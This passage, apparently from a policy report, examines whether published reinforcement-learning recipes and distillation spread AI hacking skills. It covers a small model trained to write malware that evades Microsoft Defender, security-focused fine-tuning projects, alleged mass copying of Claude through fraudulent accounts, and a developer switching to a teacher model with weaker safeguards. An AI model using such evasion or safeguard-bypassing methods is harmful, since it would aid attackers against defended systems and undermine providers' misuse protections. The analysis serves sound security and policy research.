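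The size of the improvement is uncertain. In the results section, pass@8 rises from 0.10 to between 0.88 and 0.90, but 0.10 appears to be the untrained model's score on all 50 test exercises, while the later figures cover only the easy ones. The introduction gives a rise from 0.35 to 0.88, which is probably the fairer comparison. The trained model was still unreliable, solving at most 24% of the exercises on more than four of its eight attempts.

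Muzsai and colleagues also tried the model on two tests from other sources. On picoCTF, a set of 120 exercises that includes web security and forensics, the best versions raised pass@8 from 0.10 or less to 0.18. The agent's tools may have limited that score as much as its skill did, because 95 of the exercises came with files that the agent couldn't handle efficiently. Only 25 had no such files, and a score of 0.18 is about 22 exercises. However, the version trained without hints scored only 0.08 despite doing nearly as well as the others on Random-Crypto itself, so models with almost the same score on the practised skill can evidently transfer it very differently.

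The other test consisted of 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography, and one version of the model improved from 0.04 to 0.19. Muzsai and colleagues present this as evidence of transferable problem-solving, but the gain may come mostly from answering in the right form. If a question has eight options and one right answer, eight random guesses have a 66% chance of including it. A model that scores 0.19 is doing much worse than guessing, apparently because it often fails to give a usable answer.

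### One researcher and $1,600

Outflank is a company that simulates attacks to test its clients' defences. Its researcher Kyle Avery trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to write malware that Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a widely used security product, would fail to detect. Windows Central reported in 2025 that the project took Avery about three months and that training cost $1,500 to $1,600. The malware got past Defender about 8% of the time. According to the security company xorlab, success dropped quickly against more than one security product.

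A success rate of 8% isn't negligible if failed attempts have no consequences. Someone testing privately would have about an even chance of at least one success in nine independent attempts. But real targets often run several layers of protection, and the drop in success against multiple products suggests that the model had learned more about a particular detector than about evasion in general.

*Training Specialist Models*, Outflank's announcement of Avery's conference talk, argues that small teams have an advantage in niches like this one because large laboratories train for broadly useful skills, such as mathematics and programming, and restrict work on evading security products. It also describes the model as significantly better at this task than leading general-purpose models.

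Three months of a specialist's time would normally cost far more than $1,600. In projects of this size, the expensive part is finding a task, building a reliable checker and discovering which settings work. A complete recipe supplies all three. In the attempts to replicate GPT-3, by contrast, the main obstacle was computing power. A recipe for a narrow skill could therefore save a small team most of its costs, but the team would gain only that skill.

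### Feyospace

The most ambitious project by a small team is *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., September 2026). Seven people built tens of thousands of security environments and trained three Qwen models on 164,269 trajectories, using only supervised fine-tuning and leaving reinforcement learning for later. The team also explored ways to use closed models as teachers despite their providers' restrictions, although according to its ethics statement, approaches that broke the rules did not contribute to the final training data.

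The team tested each model before and after training, in the same harness. The CTF columns combine three benchmarks.

| Starting model | CyberGym before | CyberGym after | CTF before | CTF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 29.1% | 50.1% | 28.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 9.8% | 51.3% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 54.5% | 63.2% | 45.5% | 52.2% |

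The best of the trained models ranked tenth on CyberGym's public leaderboard on September 1, a considerable achievement for a team of seven. When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best systems scored only about 20%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had reached 83.1%.

In a sample of 200 CyberGym tasks, the untrained Qwen3.6 model submitted more than one candidate solution for 24.5%, and the trained version for 3.5%, so extra guesses don't explain the trained model's improvement. Li and colleagues read the attempts and concluded that the trained model worked out a better-targeted input before submitting it.

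The gains were smaller on the CTF exercises than on CyberGym. A likely reason is that most of the security environments came from public records of software vulnerabilities, the same kind of material as CyberGym. Progress on exploitation was smaller still, and none of the three models turned a flaw into full control of a program on ExploitBench. In a separate experiment, the team trained a 125-billion-parameter model specifically on exploit tasks. This raised its share of ExploitBench's milestones from 13.0% to 19.1%, but the model still did not take full control of any program.

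Li and colleagues also tested two coding-oriented models that other developers had trained from the same Qwen3.5 model. The original model solved 19.7% of NYU CTF Bench, while one of the coding models solved 23.4% and the other only 4.8%, so extra training in a related skill can also sharply reduce hacking ability. In five of six comparisons, Feyospace's own training had the side effect of making the models easier to persuade to help with harmful requests.

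### Train now or wait?

In the Feyospace results, Qwen3.8 solved 54.5% of CyberGym without any extra training. That is more than the trained versions of both older models, one of which has over four times as many parameters. Qwen3.8 was already available when the team published, so the team's work on the older models didn't let anyone do better on CyberGym than they already could.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress between generations. Qwen3.6 uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.8 uses all 27 billion, so the newer model also does more computation per token. The 9.8% score may also understate the older model's ability. The security consultancy SRLabs ran the same Qwen3.6 model on a laptop and reported security findings almost comparable to those of cloud models, but only with the right harness (the software around the model). Searching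 code for flaws is a different task from making a program crash, but part of Feyospace's 41.5-point gain could come from the model learning to work in a particular harness.

Similarly, in Noah Lebovic's tests of open models for security work, a new Qwen model with 35 billion parameters beat the previous one, which had 397 billion. Most small teams could not hope to make up such a large difference in size by training.

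Software repair shows the same pattern over a longer period. In July 2025 Together AI announced DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained with RL on 4,500 tasks. Training used 64 processors for six days, or about 9,200 processor-hours, at least 20 times as many as one of Zhang and colleagues' runs. The model's page, *DeepSWE Preview*, reports a gain of about 20 points on SWE-bench Verified and a final score of 59.0%, but first-try accuracy was 42.2%, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement. Seven months later Alibaba released Qwen3.5, whose 9-billion-parameter model scored 57.2% on the first try before Zhang and colleagues trained it. The harnesses differed, and Zhang and colleagues' score covers 397 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 15-point lead for a much smaller model.

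The newer models also tend to be less narrow. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on software repair for six to eight days with 128 processors. The best version completed fewer than 6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Qwen3.8-27B completed 79.8% in a different harness.

Post-training still matters, since Alibaba had already done plenty of it on the newer Qwen models. A team can also wait for a better open model and then train it. Training raised Qwen3.8 from 54.5% to 63.2% on CyberGym, the best score of the three Feyospace models. But stronger starting models gained less from training. The odds of success rose almost tenfold for the weakest, about 2.4-fold for the next and 1.4-fold for Qwen3.8.

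### Do these projects show that recipes spread dangerous skills?

The Vienna and Feyospace projects provide good evidence that a recipe can improve a given model, since both tested the same model in the same harness before and after training. Random-Crypto also provides good evidence, though there is some doubt about the size of the improvement. Outflank's comparison with general-purpose models doesn't isolate the effect of training.

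There is much less evidence about real targets. Outflank's model comes closest because it was tested against a commercial security product. CyberGym uses real software but requires only crashes from known flaws. Normann and colleagues planted the weaknesses themselves, and nobody was watching the computers for intruders. Researchers carried out all four projects, and none documents an attacker using its recipe.

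Attackers could also have obtained most of the projects' skills without them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, did better than the Vienna specialist at privilege escalation and scored 70.7% on CyberGym in Feyospace's harness, ahead of all three trained models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored above 80%. An attacker who can rent a large enough machine would therefore do better to download one of those models. The specialists are useful mainly to someone who needs a model that runs cheaply on modest hardware.

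Outflank is the most likely to have added something new. Developers have little reason to teach their models to evade security products, so the next open release might not have that skill. But the claim that a specialized 7-billion-parameter model outperforms general-purpose models dates from 2025, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since then.

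## Does copying a stronger model's work make reinforcement learning unnecessary?

Someone who wants to catch up with an existing agent can often skip reinforcement learning (RL) and train a model on that agent's recorded work instead. Feyospace's models learned only this way, and most of the Vienna privilege-escalation model's improvement came from such training. But copying requires access to a model that can already do the task, and RL is still the main way to surpass that model.

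### How trajectory distillation works

A stronger model, the teacher, attempts a set of tasks. A checker discards the failed attempts, and the student learns to reproduce the rest. As *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the student estimates the probability of each token from everything that came before it, and training reduces

loss = −Σ log P(teacher's token | everything before it)

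The sum runs over the tokens the teacher wrote. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.1.

The learner therefore gets a correction on every token, whereas GRPO gives a whole attempt a single score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also points out that a trainer can filter, rebalance and reuse the teacher's demonstrations. In RL, the learner has to make new attempts each time, more than 10,000 per run in the software-repair experiments on eight processors. *SOD* (2026) trained Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and five passes through 3,000 demonstrations usually took a few hours, far less than RL on the same hardware.

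Imitation is also a more stable way to begin. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports that a search agent trained with GRPO, without first learning from demonstrations, stopped using the search tool late in training and guessed the answer instead. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem, in which the agent produced more badly formatted actions and more attempts that ran out of space. However, the demonstrations don't have to come from a stronger model. *Plan Before Search* (2026) found that a small model could supply enough to get a search agent started.

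### Where imitation stops

Training a student model on a teacher's successes exposes it to few of the mistakes it will make itself. Suppose the student has a 5% chance at each step of doing something that takes it outside the situations in its training data. After 20 steps, this will have happened in 64% of its attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the training data has no examples of how to recover. More demonstrations help only if the teacher happens to end up in similar situations.

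On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student act while the teacher scores each token. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training agents this way, the student minimises

loss = Σ [log P_student(token) − log P_teacher(token)]

averaged over its own trajectories. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the difference is 3.9, and training discourages that choice. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the difference is slightly negative and training leaves the choice largely alone. The trainer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide them.

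Tasks beyond the teacher's ability are a harder limit. If the teacher fails every attempt, the checker discards everything and the student gets no data for that task. RL has a similar problem with tasks the learner never solves, but the learner, unlike a fixed teacher, improves during training, so tasks that were useless at the start can become useful later.

Distilled skill may also transfer less well to unfamiliar tasks. *KARL* (2026) trained one search agent by RL and another by imitating expert models, then let each make several attempts in parallel. The extra attempts raised the imitator's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on familiar kinds of task, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on unfamiliar ones. The RL agent improved on both. This agrees with the small search experiment by Zhai and colleagues, in which the imitator kept repeating similar searches.

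### DeepSeek's comparison

The best-known evidence for distillation comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model R1 and used them to train several smaller models by imitation alone. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with more than 10,000 steps of RL to see whether a small model could do as well without a teacher.

| Test | 32B model after RL | 32B model after distillation |
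|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek concluded that RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. For someone who can obtain the samples, that is a strong argument for copying. But the comparison leaves out the computing power DeepSeek used to train the teacher with RL. In R1-Zero, the version that used RL alone, accuracy on the competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Distillation let the small model benefit from RL that DeepSeek had already done on a much larger one, though the small model still scored below R1's 79.8%.

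DeepSeek also expected that advancing the frontier would still require stronger base models and larger RL runs, and that RL after distillation could substantially improve the small models. The tests used questions that a model answers in one go, so they didn't test the small models on long chains of actions, where an agent's mistakes accumulate.

### The best agent can be the worst teacher

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation on agents. The researchers turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into command-line tasks and had four teacher models attempt them in the same harness. They kept 8,100 successful trajectories per teacher, all from tasks that every teacher had solved, and trained two Qwen3 models on each set. The table shows first-try success on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

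| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns in its trajectories | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Students trained on the strongest agent's work performed worst, while those trained on the weakest agent's work performed best. Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute this to how often the teachers inspected files before changing them. A student can learn little from a correct command when the teacher hasn't first looked at what it is changing. DeepSeek-V3.2 had looked at the relevant file or folder before 13.4% of its actions, compared with only 2.5% for Opus.

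Longer trajectories don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers compared DeepSeek's shortest and longest successes on the same tasks, the shortest made slightly better training data. Leaving the relevant inspections out of the training calculation lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while leaving out the same number of other turns lowered it only to 19.7%.

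Even failed trajectories were useful. The larger student reached 16.1% after training on 2,500 of them from DeepSeek, slightly more than with 8,100 successful ones from Opus. The smaller student reached only 3.5%. So a capable student may still learn how to work on a task from a teacher that can't finish it, which would make the teacher's ability less of a limit on what the student can learn.

The experiment favoured weak teachers by using only tasks that all four models had solved. This removed a strong teacher's main advantage, its successes on tasks where the others fail. The restriction made the comparison of teaching style fair, but a company trying to reach the frontier wants those harder successes. All the students also scored far below their teachers. The best result in the study, 24.3% after 15,300 trajectories, was about seven times the 32-billion-parameter model's original score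 but well below DeepSeek-V3.2's 39.3%.

### Accusations of copying on a large scale

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said the developers mainly wanted Claude's skills in agentic reasoning, tool use and programming. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven developers and gave much larger numbers.

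| Developer | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |
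| SenseTime | not named | no count |

An exchange is one request and one reply, so these figures overstate the number of demonstrations. If an agent needs 50 exchanges to finish a task, a million exchanges contain 20,000 demonstrations. Anthropic also reports that most of the exchanges it traced to Zhipu over ten days in June cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already extracted.

Some of the alleged use of Claude supported RL as well as imitation. According to Anthropic's February account, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and so supply rewards. According to its September account, Alibaba used Claude to help build RL environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. If these accounts are accurate, access to a stronger model also makes it easier to produce the parts of an RL recipe that are hardest to copy from a paper.

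Other American companies have made similar complaints, including OpenAI in a February letter to lawmakers, as Newsday reported. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six developers of making distillation the core of their strategy, in an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the developers' campaigns.

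Part of the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry replied to the agencies' advisory on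 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to unauthorised copying through false accounts, which defending the technique doesn't address.

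### Is a copy always worse than the original?

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memo about these campaigns. He wrote that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, Asia Times reported.

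A security researcher replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), arguing that the claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently. Lebovic cited GLM-5.1, which beat Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, on a set of ten private hacking scenarios. The scenarios used real vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. To succeed, an agent had to find and exploit the flaw by itself. The flaws weren't public, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

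Ten scenarios are too few to rank two models precisely, but they show that a model accused of copying can beat its alleged teacher at some hacking tasks. OpenAegis also outscored its teacher, and a developer can improve a model further by combining several teachers and continuing with RL. Lebovic also found that the newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 outperformed GLM-5.1, so the result doesn't show that copying can produce a frontier model.

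Neither side has tested the memorandum's claim directly. That would require training GLM-5.1 with and without the disputed data, and the data Zhipu used isn't publicly known. If GLM-5.1 learned little from Opus, its score can't be used to judge the limits of distillation.

The same uncertainty affects the Graphistry researchers' suspicion that Zhipu distilled GLM-5.2 from American models. The agencies' advisory supports the suspicion. In it, they accuse Zhipu of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus models by mid-2026. But Anthropic's count of Zhipu's exchanges covers June and July, and GLM-5.2 came out in June, so much of that material may have arrived too late to train it.

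Anthropic's account bears more directly on GLM-5.3. Anthropic alleges that before the release, Zhipu turned public vulnerability data into capture-the-flag exercises, collected solutions from another American company's leading model, and had Opus 4.6 grade them. If this is true, some of GLM-5.3's large improvement in hacking could have come from imitation. Zhipu's explanation that all of the improvement came from post-training would still be correct, because post-training includes imitation. But we couldn't treat the whole improvement as evidence of what RL in Zhipu's environments can do. Anthropic doesn't say how many solutions Zhipu collected or how much they helped.

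Controlled experiments have established that distillation can transfer skill. Several Chinese developers probably also collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but it has published detailed accounts, and OpenAI and US agencies have reported similar activity. Nobody has shown how much any particular Chinese model gained. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports a tougher American response including sanctions, acknowledged in spring 2026 that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory's development. The September reports add evidence about the volume of copying but not about its effect.

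### What restricting recipes would leave open

If good trajectories are the scarce input, withholding RL know-how does little to stop someone who can get them from a stronger model. That person can train on them with supervised fine-tuning, an old and simple method that nobody could now keep secret. Teaching a model a narrow skill also takes far less data than a frontier laboratory produces. CTF-Dojo used only 486 trajectories.

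The weak point of this route is access to the teacher. Providers look for unusual patterns of use, share information with one another, check customers' identities and show summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Safeguards against dangerous requests can also help. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards made the results poor. Zhipu then switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. One provider's safeguards therefore achieve little if developers can copy the same skills from a comparable model elsewhere.

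Blocking hacking requests may not be enough either. Anthropic found in its experiments that distillation from a frontier model could help a student model gain dangerous biology or hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The company gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. But general reasoning and tool use are a large part of hacking, and no provider can refuse to supply them to paying customers.

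Trajectories can also be bought. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that resells access to American models in China, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers sell records of their customers' exchanges with the models. Most buyers of access are students, programmers and other ordinary users, whose demand would keep the market going even if AI developers stopped buying. Uren therefore expects American efforts to disrupt the market to have limited success.

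An outsider can avoid the access problem by using an open-weight teacher, as the Vienna, CTF-Dojo and CyberFactory researchers did, because no provider can cut off a model that runs on the outsider's own machines. But such a teacher's skill is already available to anyone with the hardware to run it. To gain a skill that no downloadable model has, the outsider needs a closed teacher or successful RL.

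Large developers are best placed to do either, and several of them publish their weights. A hacking skill could therefore pass from a closed American model to a Chinese developer's next release, and from there to anyone who downloads it. Withholding RL recipes would not prevent this, because the final users would not need them.

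## Is computing power the real bottleneck?

Computing power costs money at four stages: pretraining a base model, building environments, post-training the model in them, and running the finished agent. Downloading a base model avoids the cost of pretraining, and a recipe mainly reduces the cost of building environments and post-training. Whoever runs the agent still has to pay for computing power on every task.

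Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, cost $2.49 to $2.69 an hour on the service RunPod at the end of April 2026, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Several of the runs described here used the H200, a somewhat better chip, so $3 an hour is a reasonable rate for converting processor-hours into dollars.

### Pretraining and post-training

DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 55 days, using 2,048 processors. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the cost at $5.6 million, compared with $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

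Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 was much cheaper than training V3. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 processor-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 itself and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, the total is $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3. This total excludes the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

More recent agent runs vary enormously in size. The INTELLECT-3 figure in the table is an upper limit because it assumes that all 512 processors were busy for the full two months.

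| Run | Processor-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One RL run on an agent with 8 billion parameters | 288 | $900 |
| One agent trained on three kinds of task | 12,600 | $38,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | $441,000 |
| INTELLECT-3, including side experiments | up to 737,000 | up to $2.2 million |

The smallest run, from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), took three days on four processors. The next smallest, from *Maco-RL* (2026), produced one broadly trained agent. *Maco-RL* also trained three separate specialists, which took a combined 13,100 processor-hours. The single agent took no more processor time than the three specialists combined and scored slightly higher, averaging 68.4% on three agent benchmarks. The specialists averaged 64.3%, each on its own benchmark.

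INTELLECT-3 also shows how a recipe can save computing power. About three quarters of the processors in its RL run only generated attempts. Senghaas and colleagues sent them new parameters in the middle of an attempt instead of waiting for it to finish. Without this method, each step took more than twice as long. A step used about 200 processor-hours, which cost about $600, so a team that didn't know the method would have paid over $1,200 per step.

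A larger saving could come from skipping experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated how much of three companies' research computing went into the final training of released models.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
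| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If followers could learn everything they needed from the leaders, they would spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter, and the error bars are wide. Still, Zhipu spent nearly 90% of its research computing on something other than final runs, even though it could read everything other laboratories had published. Published know-how evidently didn't remove the need to experiment, at least for a company trying to build leading models.

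### How much of a frontier budget goes to RL?

In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on the RL stage. Signal to Noise, a newsletter that quotes the remark, put post-training at 80% of the computing power for training frontier models by February 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training produced all the improvement over 18 months.

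The most specific figure is for Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools. It built its Composer 2.5 agent on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), 85% of the total computing power went into Cursor's own training. That total presumably includes Moonshot's pretraining. If so, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing power as Moonshot, and starting from the free model saved it only 15% of the total.

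In early 2025, downloading a base model removed about 95% of the cost of building a reasoning model such as R1. It removes much less of the cost of building a leading agent now. An outsider can avoid most of the remaining cost only by downloading a model that somebody has already post-trained.

The quality of the base model also affects how much a developer gains from spending on post-training. Cursor did extra pretraining on Kimi K2.5 before starting RL, and Rush notes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better predictions at that stage led to better results after RL. Cursor later announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. Cursor therefore chose to pay for pretraining even with a good recipe and plenty of money.

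### Environments

Environments are cheap when a model can generate them. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* spent roughly $13,000 on producing tasks and environments, which covered about 3,500 processor-hours and $2,800 in fees for closed models. Its experiments cost $183,000 for 61,000 processor-hours. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up environments and check that they run.

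Good tasks can still cost more than the training, as they did in the audit by Zhang and colleagues. A public collection of tasks can therefore save a small team more money than free computing power would.

### Running the agent

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, the model's hacking ability prompted calls to restrict open-weight models. AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that publishing the weights of such a model would not let everyone use it. An attacker would also need a good harness and enough processors to run it.

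Lambert guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters and that running a model of that size would take on the order of 100 H100s, at about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could afford this than could download the weights, though Lambert acknowledged that many could still afford it. He warned readers not to treat the numbers as ground truth.

The arithmetic roughly holds. At one byte per parameter, 8 trillion parameters take up 8,000 gigabytes, exactly the combined memory of 100 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That leaves no room for the model's working memory, but storing each parameter in half a byte would free half the space. Running the 100 processors for a day takes 2,400 processor-hours, which would have cost $6,000 to $6,500 at RunPod's prices that month. Lambert's figure is about 60% higher, which is reasonable for processors with the fast connections that such a large model needs.

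But $10,000 a day is a weak barrier against organised attackers. It would stop the teenager with a laptop in Lambert's example. A week would cost $70,000, which wouldn't stop a criminal group that expects to make more than $70,000 from one victim. A cluster of this size can also work on many targets at once.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that a model needs 8 trillion parameters to hack as well as Mythos. Four months later, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos on CyberGym with only about 750 billion parameters, though one benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would fit on 16 H100s, which would cost about $1,150 a day at $3 an hour each. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. But that finding is based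 mostly on tests of knowledge and conversation, and long agent tasks may be harder for small models.

### How fast does the running bill fall?

Epoch AI estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, agent work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in 12 months (1,000,000 ÷ 13) and $5,900 in 24 months (1,000,000 ÷ 13²).

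The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Costs fell more slowly for games than for mathematics. They fell 75-fold a year when a model first reached a given level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared prices across thousands of models and found a much slower decline of 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.1 (e^0.73).

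| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's average | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 7-fold | Epoch AI's low figure for games | $143,000 | $20,000 |
| 4.7-fold | Epoch AI's rate for two-year-old levels | $213,000 | $45,000 |
| 2.1-fold | Zhu's quality-adjusted prices | $482,000 | $232,000 |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that differ even more, including a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

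Epoch AI and Zhu disagree partly because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper. Both findings can be true if users keep moving to harder work. An attacker who needs only last year's capabilities benefits from the rapid decline, but one who wants the newest may keep paying a similar amount. Epoch AI's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so it is unclear how well the 13-fold rate applies to hacking agents.

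The 13-fold figure also describes using models, not training them. Much of the fall comes from switching to newer, more efficient models, which doesn't make an old training run cheaper to repeat. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI performance falls six times as fast as the price of computing. On a logarithmic scale, that means the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year (13^(1/6) ≈ 1.5). A $1 million training run, repeated without changes, would then cost about $650,000 after one year and $425,000 after two. Better methods would lower the cost further, and published recipes are one way for outsiders to get them.

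### Moonshot's shortage

The clearest evidence that computing power still limits developers comes from China. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases, normally about six months, to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, a practice that a US rule began to restrict in November. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot gave up one such arrangement in Indonesia that month.

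Moonshot already knows how to train a leading open model, so a recipe would not solve its problem. The abandoned deal was worth nearly 70 times the upper estimate for INTELLECT-3. However, the expected delay hasn't happened, and the forecast assumes a complete loss of access.

Zhipu's delay is harder to interpret. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned November release. The Business Times attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and reports that the chip restrictions could postpone the model further. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models three or four times as large. A developer short of processors can therefore still make progress on a smaller model.

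Buying chips instead of renting them has also become difficult. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 processors. Running a model also takes computing power, and DeepSeek reportedly limited its free users in November to save it (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). But an attacker would need less than DeepSeek, which serves a very large public, because they only have to run the model for themselves.

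### Who runs out of computing power?

Computing power is the main limit for anyone who wants to pretrain a new leading model or build an agent more capable than today's best. They need tens or hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of processors, and a published recipe saves only part of that cost.

Computing power also limits someone with a single graphics card, who can't run GLM-5.3 or train it further but can still run a small specialized model, such as the Vienna privilege-escalation model.

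Computing power is usually not the bottleneck for a group that can spend between tens of thousands and a few million dollars. Such a group can rent enough processors to run the strongest open models and to give a medium-sized one substantial further training. It is more likely to lack the tasks and know-how that a recipe supplies. Whether it needs them depends on how capable the open models already are.

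Such a group still depends on the large developers' processors, because its base models come from companies like Moonshot and Zhipu. If a chip shortage delays those companies' next releases by six months, everyone who plans to download the models must also wait six months longer.

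## How close are downloadable models to the frontier in hacking?

The best downloadable models hack about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. They come closest on short tasks, such as reproducing a known flaw, and are further behind on attacks with many steps that depend on each other.

This delay, the open-weight lag, affects how useful a recipe is. When the lag is shorter, free models already have more of the skills that people would otherwise need a recipe to train. But a shorter lag also helps anyone who does train, because reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a better model and has more successes to learn from.

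### The British tests

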